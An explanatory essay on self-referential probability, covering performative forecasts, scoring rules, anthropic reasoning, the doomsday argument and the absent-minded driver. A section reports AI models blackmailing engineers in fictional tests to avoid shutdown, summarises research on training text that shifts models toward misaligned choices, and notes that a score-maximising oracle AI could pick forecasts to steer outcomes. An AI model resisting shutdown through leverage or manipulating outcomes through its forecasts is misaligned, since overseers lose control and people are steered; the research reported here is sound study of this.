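Of the three self-consistent forecasts, only the low and high ones are stable. Near a self-consistent forecast, each round of publishing and correcting multiplies a small error by roughly the slope of f at that point, so the error shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1 and grows if it is outside that range. Here the slope is 5.4p(1 − p), which is 0.3 at both 0.059 and 0.941 but 1.35 at 0.5. An analyst who starts at 45% will move to 43.3%, 41.0% and 37.9%, and eventually to 5.9%. If she starts at 55%, she will end at 94.1%.

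*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which a newspaper forecasts the probability of a bank run and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, and again only the middle one is unstable.

As with the couple in the divorce example, more evidence cannot settle which figure is right, and the analyst can only ask which one would be better to publish. A 6% risk of war is better than a 94% risk, so she has a strong reason to announce 6% if people will believe her. But this is a practical reason for announcing 6%, not evidence that war is unlikely. If the public is already convinced that war is coming, they may ignore her forecast, and it may also be wrong.

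The philosopher Hilary Greaves devised a purer case, called Leap. A man is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him so much that his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Here f(p) = p, so every credence from 0 to 1 is self-consistent. If he is 20% confident, for example, he has a 20% chance. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a forum post about self-confidence and similar cases, recommends choosing the most productive of the self-confirming beliefs. This is sound advice for the man, if he can follow it, but evidence about his legs or the width of the chasm would not favor one credence over another.

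### People who defy predictions

Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, and a rebellious test subject named Bob. If Bob sees a prediction that gives an act a probability of 50% or more, he refuses to do it, and if he sees a lower figure, he does it. The machine predicts Bob's actions very well as long as he doesn't see its predictions, but any prediction it shows him will be inaccurate.

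Askell compares this with the halting problem in computer science, where a program meant to predict the behavior of every other program fails on one designed to do the opposite of what it predicts. Three assumptions conflict: the machine can accurately predict any process, Bob always defies the prediction he is shown, and he can be shown the machine's prediction of his response. Askell is willing to give up the first. She thinks this may not be very worrying, because predictions fail here only when they affect what they predict.

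This seems right, but it rules out only a figure that would remain correct after people whose reactions affect the outcome had heard it. A researcher who sees the machine print "70%" before Bob does can still be almost certain that Bob will refuse. In the threshold example, an official who knows that the agency is about to publish 25% can be confident that the risk will be 5%. Both have ordinary credences, which are likely to be right as long as they keep them to themselves.

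The forecaster's influence also matters. Suppose nothing an analyst could publish would change the risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Then all the values of f lie within a tenth of a point of each other, so if she publishes any one of them, her forecast will be off by at most that much. This holds even if f has jumps and no forecast is exactly right. Most people who state a p(doom) are in her position, though the head of a government or of a leading AI company may have more influence.

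### A sentence about its own probability

Keeping your forecast to yourself doesn't help if the credence itself affects the outcome. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". This is the lamp example with a different threshold, and no exact credence matches the probability that results from holding it.

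They study such claims using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 80% means anyone may buy or sell a share for 80 cents. The prices change from day to day. They satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trading strategy that a computer could run reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices.

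For each day *n*, there is a mathematical sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents. The prices of these sentences provably converge to 80 cents as *n* increases, because a trader could exploit any other pattern. If the price kept returning to 75 cents, the sentences would be true on those days, and a trader who bought each time would gain 25 cents a share, without limit. If it kept returning to 85 cents, the sentences would be false on those days, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares for 85 cents each.

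A trader can't do as well by buying at 79.999 cents, even though the sentence is true at that price too, because the size of a trader's order must, by definition, vary continuously with the price. A trader who buys heavily just below 80 cents must buy almost as heavily at 80 cents, where the sentence is false and the shares are worth nothing. The price can therefore settle so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it will fall on. The reasoner then considers the sentence about 80% likely to be true.

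The theorem doesn't solve f(p) = p, which has no solution. On any given day the sentence is either true or false, and someone who could read the exact price would know which. The theorem also applies only to the long run, and gives no useful limit on how long the prices take to settle. But it shows that a reasoner can have a steady and sensible credence in a claim about that same credence, provided that she knows her own credence only approximately. The woman with the lamp had no stable credence because she was assumed to know hers exactly.

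Work in logic supports this diagnosis. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) gives consistent axioms for probabilities that apply to statements about those same probabilities. It then shows that adding an axiom of perfect self-knowledge leads to a contradiction. Under this axiom, if a statement has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. The contradiction comes from a sentence stating that its own probability is not 1. The added axiom makes this sentence provable, but anything provable must have probability 1, which makes the sentence false.

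### Why good scores can reward bad forecasts

In machine learning, performative prediction is the study of predictions that affect what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework with the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two properties one might want in a predictive model. A model is performatively stable if, on the data that results from using it, no other model would do better. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller average error when each is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

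Companies often respond to changing data by retraining their models repeatedly, much as the analyst kept correcting her forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the data does not respond too sharply to the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle, as happened to the analyst who didn't know the government's threshold.

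Stability corresponds to self-consistency, but a forecaster who wants a good score will aim for optimality. Forecasting tournaments often use squared error. If the forecast is p, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it doesn't. When the forecast has no influence, this is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true credence. When the forecast has influence, her expected penalty is

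f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p².

In the example where alarm makes people careful, f(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p and the penalty simplifies to 0.5 − 1.4p + 1.8p². The penalty is lowest, at 0.2278, for a forecast of about 38.9%, although the risk after that forecast is only 34.4%. The self-consistent forecast of 35.7% has a penalty of 0.2296. The difference is small, but the reason for it applies beyond this example. Exaggerating a little pushes the true risk further from 50%, and events whose chances are far from 50% are easier to predict.

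Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper scoring rule, the outcome's probability can depend on the forecast in such a way that only one forecast is self-consistent but a different one scores better. If that dependence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is 0 or 1. In their simulations with squared error, forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10%.

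The effect is worse in the arms race. The curve there is symmetrical, so a forecast of p and a forecast of 1 − p have the same expected penalty. The self-consistent forecasts of 5.9% and 94.1% both have an expected penalty of 0.056. The forecaster can do slightly better by announcing about 1.4%, which leads to a 5% risk of war, or about 98.6%, which leads to a 95% risk. If she cares only about her score, she would be as willing to steer the two states into a war as away from one.

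Human forecasters normally care whether there is a war. Oesterheld and colleagues are more concerned about "oracle AI", a proposed system that would only answer questions and make forecasts. People might hope such a system is safer than one that acts. If its designers trained it to maximize a score, it could learn to choose forecasts for their effects.

The problem has partial remedies. When a question has only two possible answers and the forecaster's influence is limited, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules whose best forecasts are as close to self-consistent as one likes. They prove that this is impossible with three or more answers. Prediction markets and some gradual learning methods do better, leading to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits that sometimes let the user check whether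 an expert misreported, and finds simple scoring rules that then discourage manipulation. But even a scoring method that rewards self-consistency gives the forecaster in the arms race no reason to prefer 5.9% to 94.1%.

### Calibration when outcomes respond

One can check a long record instead of scoring each forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can become calibrated in the long run, even against an opponent who tries to make events happen exactly when she calls them unlikely. The opponent may know her method, but he must act before he learns which forecast she has randomly drawn.

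People who respond to a published forecast have already seen it, so the forecaster lacks that protection. Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed a method for this harder case in 2005 and called it defensive forecasting. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, a 2025 survey by Juan Carlos Perdomo and Benjamin Recht, describes such methods as correcting past mistakes instead of trying to predict the future.

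In the version Perdomo uses, the forecaster adds up her past errors (outcome minus forecast) for each forecast she might announce, giving more weight to errors made on similar occasions with similar forecasts. If the total for a forecast of 1 is positive, she has been too low, and she announces 1. If the total for a forecast of 0 is negative, she has been too high, and she announces 0. Otherwise she looks for a forecast at which the total is zero. Whatever happens next, the new error cannot reinforce the old ones, so her accumulated error grows only with the square root of the number of forecasts, and her average error shrinks towards zero.

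Perdomo proves that one can turn this procedure into a single forecasting rule that works however people respond, even if their response has jumps. In the threshold example, the rule would in effect announce a figure just below 20% about three-fifths of the time and 20% the rest of the time. The risk would be 30% after the lower figure and 5% after the higher one, which averages 20%. The forecasts would pass a test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike but fail one that separates 19.99% from 20%, just as a trader who could see the exact price of the self-referential sentence could have exploited it.

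Calibration is therefore possible, but it is a weak guarantee. If the forecaster checks only that her average forecast matches the average outcome, she passes by following a procedure that has her announce either 0 or 1 every time. Even under much stricter tests, a calibrated forecast may be useless. Perdomo gives an example in which the true chance is one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly 50% makes it 51%. A forecaster who announces figures very close to 50% passes every test that varies continuously with the forecast. Her expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If she had announced 0, the event would have had a 1% chance and her expected squared error would have been 0.01. If the event is a disaster, her calibrated forecasts leave its chance at about 50%, when a false forecast of 0 would nearly have prevented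 it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) had already found that a stable model can have the largest error of any model.

These methods also need many chances to learn from past errors. An agency that forecasts epidemics or bank failures may get enough of them, but nobody can build a track record of forecasting human extinction.

### Do predictions of dangerous AI come true by being read?

Forecasts about AI can influence AI systems unusually directly. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting huge amounts of text, including articles and stories in which AI turns against people. A model that has learned to predict bad behavior from an AI might behave badly when told it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means aims or behavior that conflict with what people intend.

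Anthropic suspects it has seen an example. Some of its models, like those of other companies, blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. This is an opinion about one company's models, and testing it requires comparing models that differ only in their training text.

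In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained such models on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions.

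| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents about bad behavior raised the rate by six percentage points in the situations they covered and had no effect elsewhere. Removing discussion of AI made a larger difference, but the filter removed neutral as well as hostile discussion, so this doesn't isolate the effect of gloomy predictions. Examples of good behavior had by far the largest effect.

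Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, similar to what developers use to make a model helpful and safe. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one given good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on extra stories of bad behavior now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. One possible explanation is that bad behavior is easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it. The researchers acknowledge that two-choice questions are a simple test, and that they couldn't afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance.

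In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning but not in safety. On the questions from the earlier study, the copies ranked as expected, with smaller differences than before. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models had to carry out tasks, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may matter more than whether the AI in them behaves well.

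Other results on good examples are mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work to reduce blackmail and similar behavior in Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's summary, stories about admirable AI, together with documents about the principles it wants its models to follow, improved behavior even in tests that looked nothing like the stories.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found such effects fragile. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about ship dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit, the figure fell to 13%, although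 the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. The experiment tested whether training on text can give a model a motive and didn't involve predictions of misbehavior, but it suggests that a small amount of later training can outweigh the effect of much more text.

On its own, this route probably gives f a slight upward slope, since more text about misbehaving AI may lead to slightly more misbehavior. Several forecasts can be self-consistent only if f rises at least as steeply as the diagonal somewhere. Tice and colleagues added almost 2,800 documents about bad behavior for each question they covered, and moved the answers by six points. If researchers changed their published p(doom) from 10% to 20%, they would alter far less of a model's training text. The reactions of governments, companies and voters to the same change could be much larger, but no experiment has measured them.

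## Does having survived distort an estimate of catastrophe?

Nobody can build a track record of forecasting human extinction, but our species has survived for about 200,000 years and life on Earth for nearly four billion, which seems to be evidence that natural dangers are small. Some researchers think this evidence is misleading, because nobody would be here to notice if a catastrophe had killed everyone. They call this an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can collect evidence only where they exist. Similarly, a fishing net with six-inch holes brings up no small fish, however many there are in the pond.

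### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate the bias with an enormous volcanic eruption. Suppose that it had a 50% chance of happening during some past period, and that people had a 10% chance of surviving it. Now picture 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 of them there is no eruption, and on 50 of the other 500 people survive one. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, only 50 of which have an eruption in their past:

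P(eruption | observers exist) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%.

The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the share of surviving planets that have had one. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity.

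"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" uses the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that no observer could find in her own past. Nobody could discover, for example, that an asteroid 100 kilometers wide hit the Earth a million years ago. The paper argues that the shadow affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, as far as those estimates rely on traces left on Earth. The shadow matters much less for disasters that most populations survive. Suppose half of all inhabited planets have a supervolcanic eruption, and each population has a 90% chance of surviving it. About 47% of the planets still inhabited would then have an eruption in their past, which is close to the true 50%.

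The arithmetic is correct, but it starts from a known chance of catastrophe and works out what survivors will see in their record. An analyst has to do the reverse and estimate the chance from the record.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a catastrophe that would leave no observers is either 50% or 10% per century, and finds the two equally plausible. A century then passes without the catastrophe happening.

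She might take her own existence as given. She would then be certain to find a clean record under either hypothesis, so finding one doesn't help her choose between them. She still thinks the two equally likely, and her estimate for the next century is the average, 30%.

Alternatively, she might count survival as evidence. Survival had a 90% chance if the risk is low and a 50% chance if it is high, so it favors the lower risk by 1.8 to 1. Her credence in the lower risk rises to 64%, and her estimate for the next century falls to about 24%. After ten centuries without a catastrophe, the odds are 1.8 to the tenth power, or about 357 to 1, and her estimate is 10.1%. If she had taken her existence as given throughout, her estimate would still be 30%.

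A choice between two machines shows what is wrong with ignoring survival. One machine has a 50% chance of killing everybody each time it runs and the other has a 10% chance, but nobody knows which is which. People pick one at random, run it and survive, and then have to run one of the two again. If their survival is no evidence about which machine they picked, they have no reason to prefer it for the second run. But a policy of using the same machine twice gives them a 53% chance of surviving both runs, while switching gives them only 45%. Someone who takes existence as given could still decide in advance to stay with the same machine, but then her choice would not depend on her credences after the first run.

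Physicists face the same question about evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) considers whether the existence of life supports the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. It acknowledges that its argument works only if we may treat life's existence as evidence instead of assuming it from the start.

### When people have survived some disasters

The original model allows people to survive an eruption, so their record may contain some eruptions. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that if such a record is long, the frequency of eruptions in it is a good guide to their true chance. He accepts that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than we would expect from the true chance. But their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel.

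For example, suppose people have a 10% chance of surviving any eruption, they have lived through 11 periods, and geologists find exactly one eruption in that time. We can then compare two possible chances of an eruption per period, 1/2 and 1/11.

- Survival favors 1/11. The chance of getting through a period alive is 55% if eruptions have a chance of 1/2, and about 92% if they have a chance of 1/11. Over 11 periods this favors 1/11 by about 281 to 1.
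- Among survivors, the record favors 1/2. If the chance is 1/2, survivors typically find one eruption in 11 periods, as in the original model. If it is 1/11, they typically find about one in 101. One eruption in 11 periods therefore favors 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1.
- Together, the evidence favors 1/11 by 281 to 3.9, or about 72 to 1.

A coin that lands heads once in 11 tosses gives exactly the same odds when we compare a 1/11 chance of heads with a 1/2 chance. The probability that people survived all the eruptions cancels exactly because, once we know how many eruptions there were, it depends only on how deadly they are, not on how often they happen.

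Thomas makes the same point with a dog that sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. Someone who has counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Thomas thinks anyone who multiplies the observed frequency by 5.5 is neglecting a base rate, like a doctor who interprets a test without considering how common the disease is.

The 2010 paper contains a formula that supports him. For a series of *N* possible disasters, each with chance α of happening and chance β of killing everyone if it happens, Ćirković and colleagues give the probability that observers exist and find *k* disasters in their past. Apart from a constant, it is

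α^*k* (1 − α)^(*N* − *k*) × (1 − β)^*k*.

Here α appears only in the first two factors, which are the same as for harmless events. So if an analyst's initial opinions about α and β are independent, as they are in the paper, the deadliness of the disasters does not affect her estimate of how often they happen.

A defender of the shadow may reply that a dog's silence is different from one's own existence, because a person can hear a dog bark but can't observe her own absence. Thomas answers with the example of Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. Unlike Jack, who lives on Earth, she could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone there. But the Earthlings have survived, and Jack and Jill know the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. There is one Jack and one Jill however common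 eruptions are, so neither can learn anything about volcanoes from this difference. Jack should therefore find the record as reassuring as Jill does.

Thomas applies this to a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. They found that humanity's 200,000-year history supports an annual risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 1 in 14,000. But they worried that a species might need a long time to become able to study its own past. If it needed nearly all of those 200,000 years, any species able to ask about its risk would already have a long history, and after their correction for this, the record would provide almost no evidence about the risk. Thomas replies that we learn from biology and history that a species needs a long safe period, and that this, together with our having survived that period, is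 good evidence that the risk is low.

I find this persuasive for a single planet with a known history. But Jack and Jill's agreement depends on an assumption about what a person may infer from being one observer rather than another, and philosophers disagree about that assumption.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

*Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002) sets out the two rules that dominate this debate. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were randomly selected from a group of observers called her reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also take her existence as evidence that many observers exist. If one hypothesis implies twice as many observers as another, her existence doubles its odds relative to the other. Both rules concern self-locating credences, which are degrees of belief about who, where or when one is. Philosophers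 also disagree about these rules in a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty.

The doomsday argument shows how much can depend on the choice. In Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, there are two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live, 200 billion or 200 trillion. About 60 billion people have been born so far, so a person alive today has a birth rank of roughly 60 billion. Under the self-sampling assumption, the probability of having any particular rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. Learning her rank therefore shifts the odds by 1,000 to 1 towards the smaller total. If she began with a credence of only 5% in that total, she ends with

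0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/1000) ≈ 98%.

Bostrom compares this to drawing a numbered ball from an urn that holds either ten balls or a million. If the ball is number 7, the urn almost certainly holds ten.

The self-indication assumption cancels the shift. The second hypothesis has 1,000 times as many people, so a person's existence favors it by 1,000 to 1. Her birth rank then favors the first hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, and her estimate returns to 5%.

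The 5,100-year figure that Beard and colleagues found comes from a simpler version of the argument, used by the physicist J. Richard Gott. If we are observing humanity at a random moment in its history, there is a 2.5% chance that we are in the last fortieth of it. Humanity's future would then be shorter than 1/39 of its 200,000-year past, or about 5,100 years. Bostrom objects that this ignores everything else we know. For example, a terrorist with a truck full of explosives should not use Stonehenge's age to estimate how long it will last.

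In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) defends the self-indication assumption. In his example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Self-sampling alone makes heads 99% likely, while adding self-indication makes it 50%. Olum then compares two experiments that draw on a huge pool of volunteers. In the first, the experimenter picks either ten or 1,000 of them at random, so being picked is evidence that she wanted 1,000. In the second, she has promised to include you either way, so being picked is not evidence for either number. Olum thinks real life resembles the first experiment, because nobody was guaranteed to exist.

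He also shows that self-sampling has odd consequences. For example, a gambler plans to use her winnings to found space colonies, which would greatly increase the number of people who ever live. She would have to think her fair dice were likely to lose, because winning would make her one of the earliest humans. The probabilities can also depend on whether the reference class includes chimpanzees, even for someone who knows she isn't a chimpanzee.

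Self-indication also has an awkward consequence, because it favors universes with many observers before any astronomical evidence is considered. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives an example using a related rule. Under that rule and certain starting assumptions, a woman who had spent her whole life in a jail cell could be 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets, simply because she exists. Bostrom rejects self-indication, although he also thinks the doomsday argument fails.

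Brewer and his co-authors propose a compromise. They multiply the probability that someone with an observer's exact memories exists by the probability of picking that observer from all observers. The observer's existence then shows little more than that the universe was likely to contain at least one observer. But their rule still favors smaller populations, as the doomsday argument does. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, uses a principle about known chances to reach the opposite result. The principle is roughly that someone who knows a coin is fair should normally give heads a credence of 1/2, however many people will live if it lands heads.

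*Solving the Doomsday argument* argues that the different rules correctly answer different questions. Suppose that history runs many times, and that half the runs end after 200 billion people and half after 200 trillion. Each run contains one person with a given early birth rank, so half of the people with that rank live in short runs. But if someone picks a run at random, then picks a person at random from it, and that person has the early rank, the run is almost certainly short. The dispute is about which of these two cases resembles the situation of a person who simply finds herself alive.

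### How much the rule changes the estimate

The same rules determine whether the anthropic shadow exists. In the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe is either 50% or 10% per century. Suppose that if people survive the first century, as many live after it as before it. There may be one inhabited planet, or a great many that all face the same unknown risk. The table gives the odds in favor of the lower risk for someone who finds herself alive after one century without a catastrophe.

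| Rule | One planet | Many planets |
|---|---|---|
| Take one's existence as given | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Self-indication | 1.8 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 1.8 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Self-sampling only from people alive after the century | 1.8 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

With only one planet, there is no shadow under either assumption. With many planets, some people will survive whichever hypothesis is true, so a person who compares herself only with other survivors learns nothing about the hypotheses from having survived. This is the best defense of the shadow, but it works only if there are other planets and the reference class is narrow. It is hard to see why the class should leave out everyone who lived earlier. Olum also finds it strange that our prospects should depend on distant civilizations that can never affect us.

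The figure of 1.4 to 1 again reflects the doomsday argument, since a low risk means more people in total. The argument's effect shrinks as the record grows. After ten centuries without a catastrophe, with equal populations, self-sampling from everyone gives a risk of about 10.4% for the next century, compared with 10.1% under self-indication. Only the rules that give 1 to 1 still give a risk of 30%.

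Every entry in the table is a definite number. The axioms of probability don't determine which rule to use, but an analyst who adopts one and specifies her starting credences can calculate her answer. The difficulty here is the disputed convention described earlier, whereas the woman with the lamp had no stable credence to adopt.

An analyst can sometimes avoid the dispute by using evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's survival. Ćirković and colleagues point out that telescope searches now matter more than craters for estimating the danger from asteroids. The anthropic shadow also hardly matters for a new technology, which has little past record to distort. The doomsday argument is harder to avoid because it applies to extinction from any cause. If the total number of people who ever live must be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, someone who gives the smaller total a 10% chance should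 raise that to 99% under self-sampling but leave it at 10% under self-indication. She couldn't learn which rule to use by studying the danger further.

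## What happens when a probability depends on the estimator's own plan?

The doomsday argument takes a person's place in history as given. In other problems, a person's plan affects where she is likely to be, so her probabilities change when her plan does. If she also uses those probabilities to choose the plan, her reasoning seems circular.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

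A plan to leave at every exit gets him 0, and a plan to continue at every exit gets him 1. He can do better by leaving it partly to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

This is largest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose he adopts this plan and later reaches an exit. If he made the trip many times, he would see the first exit every time and the second exit on two-thirds of the trips. Three out of every five exits he saw would be first exits, so his credence that this is the first one should be 3/5. In general, if he continues past an exit with probability p, that credence should be 1/(1 + p).

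He now reconsiders. Continuing with some new probability r is worth 4r − 3r² if he is at the first exit and r + 4(1 − r), or 4 − 3r, if he is at the second. The average is

(3/5)(4r − 3r²) + (2/5)(4 − 3r) = 1.6 + 1.2r − 1.8r²,

which is largest when r is 1/3. So he apparently ought to halve his chance of continuing. Yet his preferences haven't changed, and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and not know which one it was. Judged from the bar, the new plan is worth only 1, no better than always continuing.

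The same calculation would also lead him to change the revised plan. If he continues with probability 1/3, his credence that he is at the first exit should be 3/4, and the calculation now gives 1/2 as the best probability of continuing. Starting from any p, it gives 2/3 − p/2, and repeating it leads to 4/9, the only value it leaves unchanged. Like a self-consistent forecast, this plan gives him no reason to revise it, but its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is only about 1.19.

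He might instead let his credence and his plan vary together and choose the p with the highest average value at an exit. That gives about 0.53, which is also worse than 2/3. Commenters on *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a forum post about the problem, pointed out that this average counts a trip past both exits twice, although the trip pays only once.

### What he controls at an exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in a paper also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit decides only what to do there. He should assume that he will follow, or has followed, the original plan at the other exit, and compare his two options:

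- Leaving is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, which averages (3/5 × 0) + (2/5 × 4) = 8/5.
- Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, because he will then get home with probability 1/3 and reach the motel with probability 2/3. It is worth 1 at the second. The average is (3/5 × 2) + (2/5 × 1) = 8/5.

The options are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. The naive recalculation was wrong because it mixed two plans. It assumed that he would follow the new plan at the second exit if he was now at the first, but that he had followed the old plan at the first if he was already at the second.

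Piccione and Rubinstein prove that if the driver can randomize, the best advance plan always passes this test, though other plans may pass it too. If he cannot randomize, no plan passes. When he plans to continue, leaving looks better once he is at an exit, with an expected payoff of 2 against 1. When he plans to leave, he knows that he is at the first exit, and continuing once would get him home. The forum post therefore recommends the simpler method of working out the best plan at the bar and carrying it out, without using the credence.

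In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" could convince the driver that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he does at an identical exit. Under causal decision theory, he should ignore such evidence, because an act is judged only by what it causes. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses this theory to extend the method of Aumann and his co-authors to games. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning at the exit plausible, but they think it obvious that a driver who can commit himself in the bar should commit to 2/3.

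That agreement matters more than the dispute about the exit. Once the driver has a plan, his credence of 3/5 is definite, and he goes wrong only if he holds that credence fixed while changing the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that standard decision theory assumes that the possible states of the world don't depend on what the person does, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first.

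The problem doesn't require memory loss either. They mention an older interpretation in which the decision maker is an organization whose members act separately on the same instructions. Suppose a government writes one rule for inspectors who can't tell whether a colleague has already checked a dangerous shipment. The government should compare the expected results of whole rules, because the rule partly determines how often an inspector is the last one who can stop a shipment.

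### Sleeping Beauty and her bets

A credence can shift in this way even for someone who makes no plan. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that leaves the road at each of two exits with probability 1/2. When he sets out, his chance of reaching the end of the road is 1/4. When he reaches an exit and can't tell which one it is, his credence that it is the first is 2/3, so his credence in reaching the end is (2/3 × 1/4) + (1/3 × 1/2), or 1/3. His credence has risen even though he has learned nothing, since he already knew that he would reach an exit.

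A $30 ticket that pays $100 at the end of the road is therefore worth buying at an exit but not at the start. These two verdicts are consistent because someone who buys at every exit holds two tickets whenever he reaches the end. He gains $5 a trip on average.

The philosopher Adam Elga made a similar problem famous in 2000. Experimenters put a woman called Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed heads, they don't wake her again during the experiment. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday, then wake her again on Tuesday. Whenever she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

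Halfers say 1/2 because she was sure on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing about the coin when she does. Thirders say 1/3. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) restates the principle Elga used, that similar positions within the same possible world deserve equal credence. Given tails, Monday and Tuesday are therefore equally likely. Elga added that if she learns it is Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. So Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails each have probability 1/3.

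A halfer who updates in the usual way must raise her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, which seems too high for a fair coin. "Double halfers" keep it at 1/2 both before and after learning this, but they have to change the updating rule. In the terms of the previous section, the halfer relies on self-sampling alone and the thirder adds self-indication.

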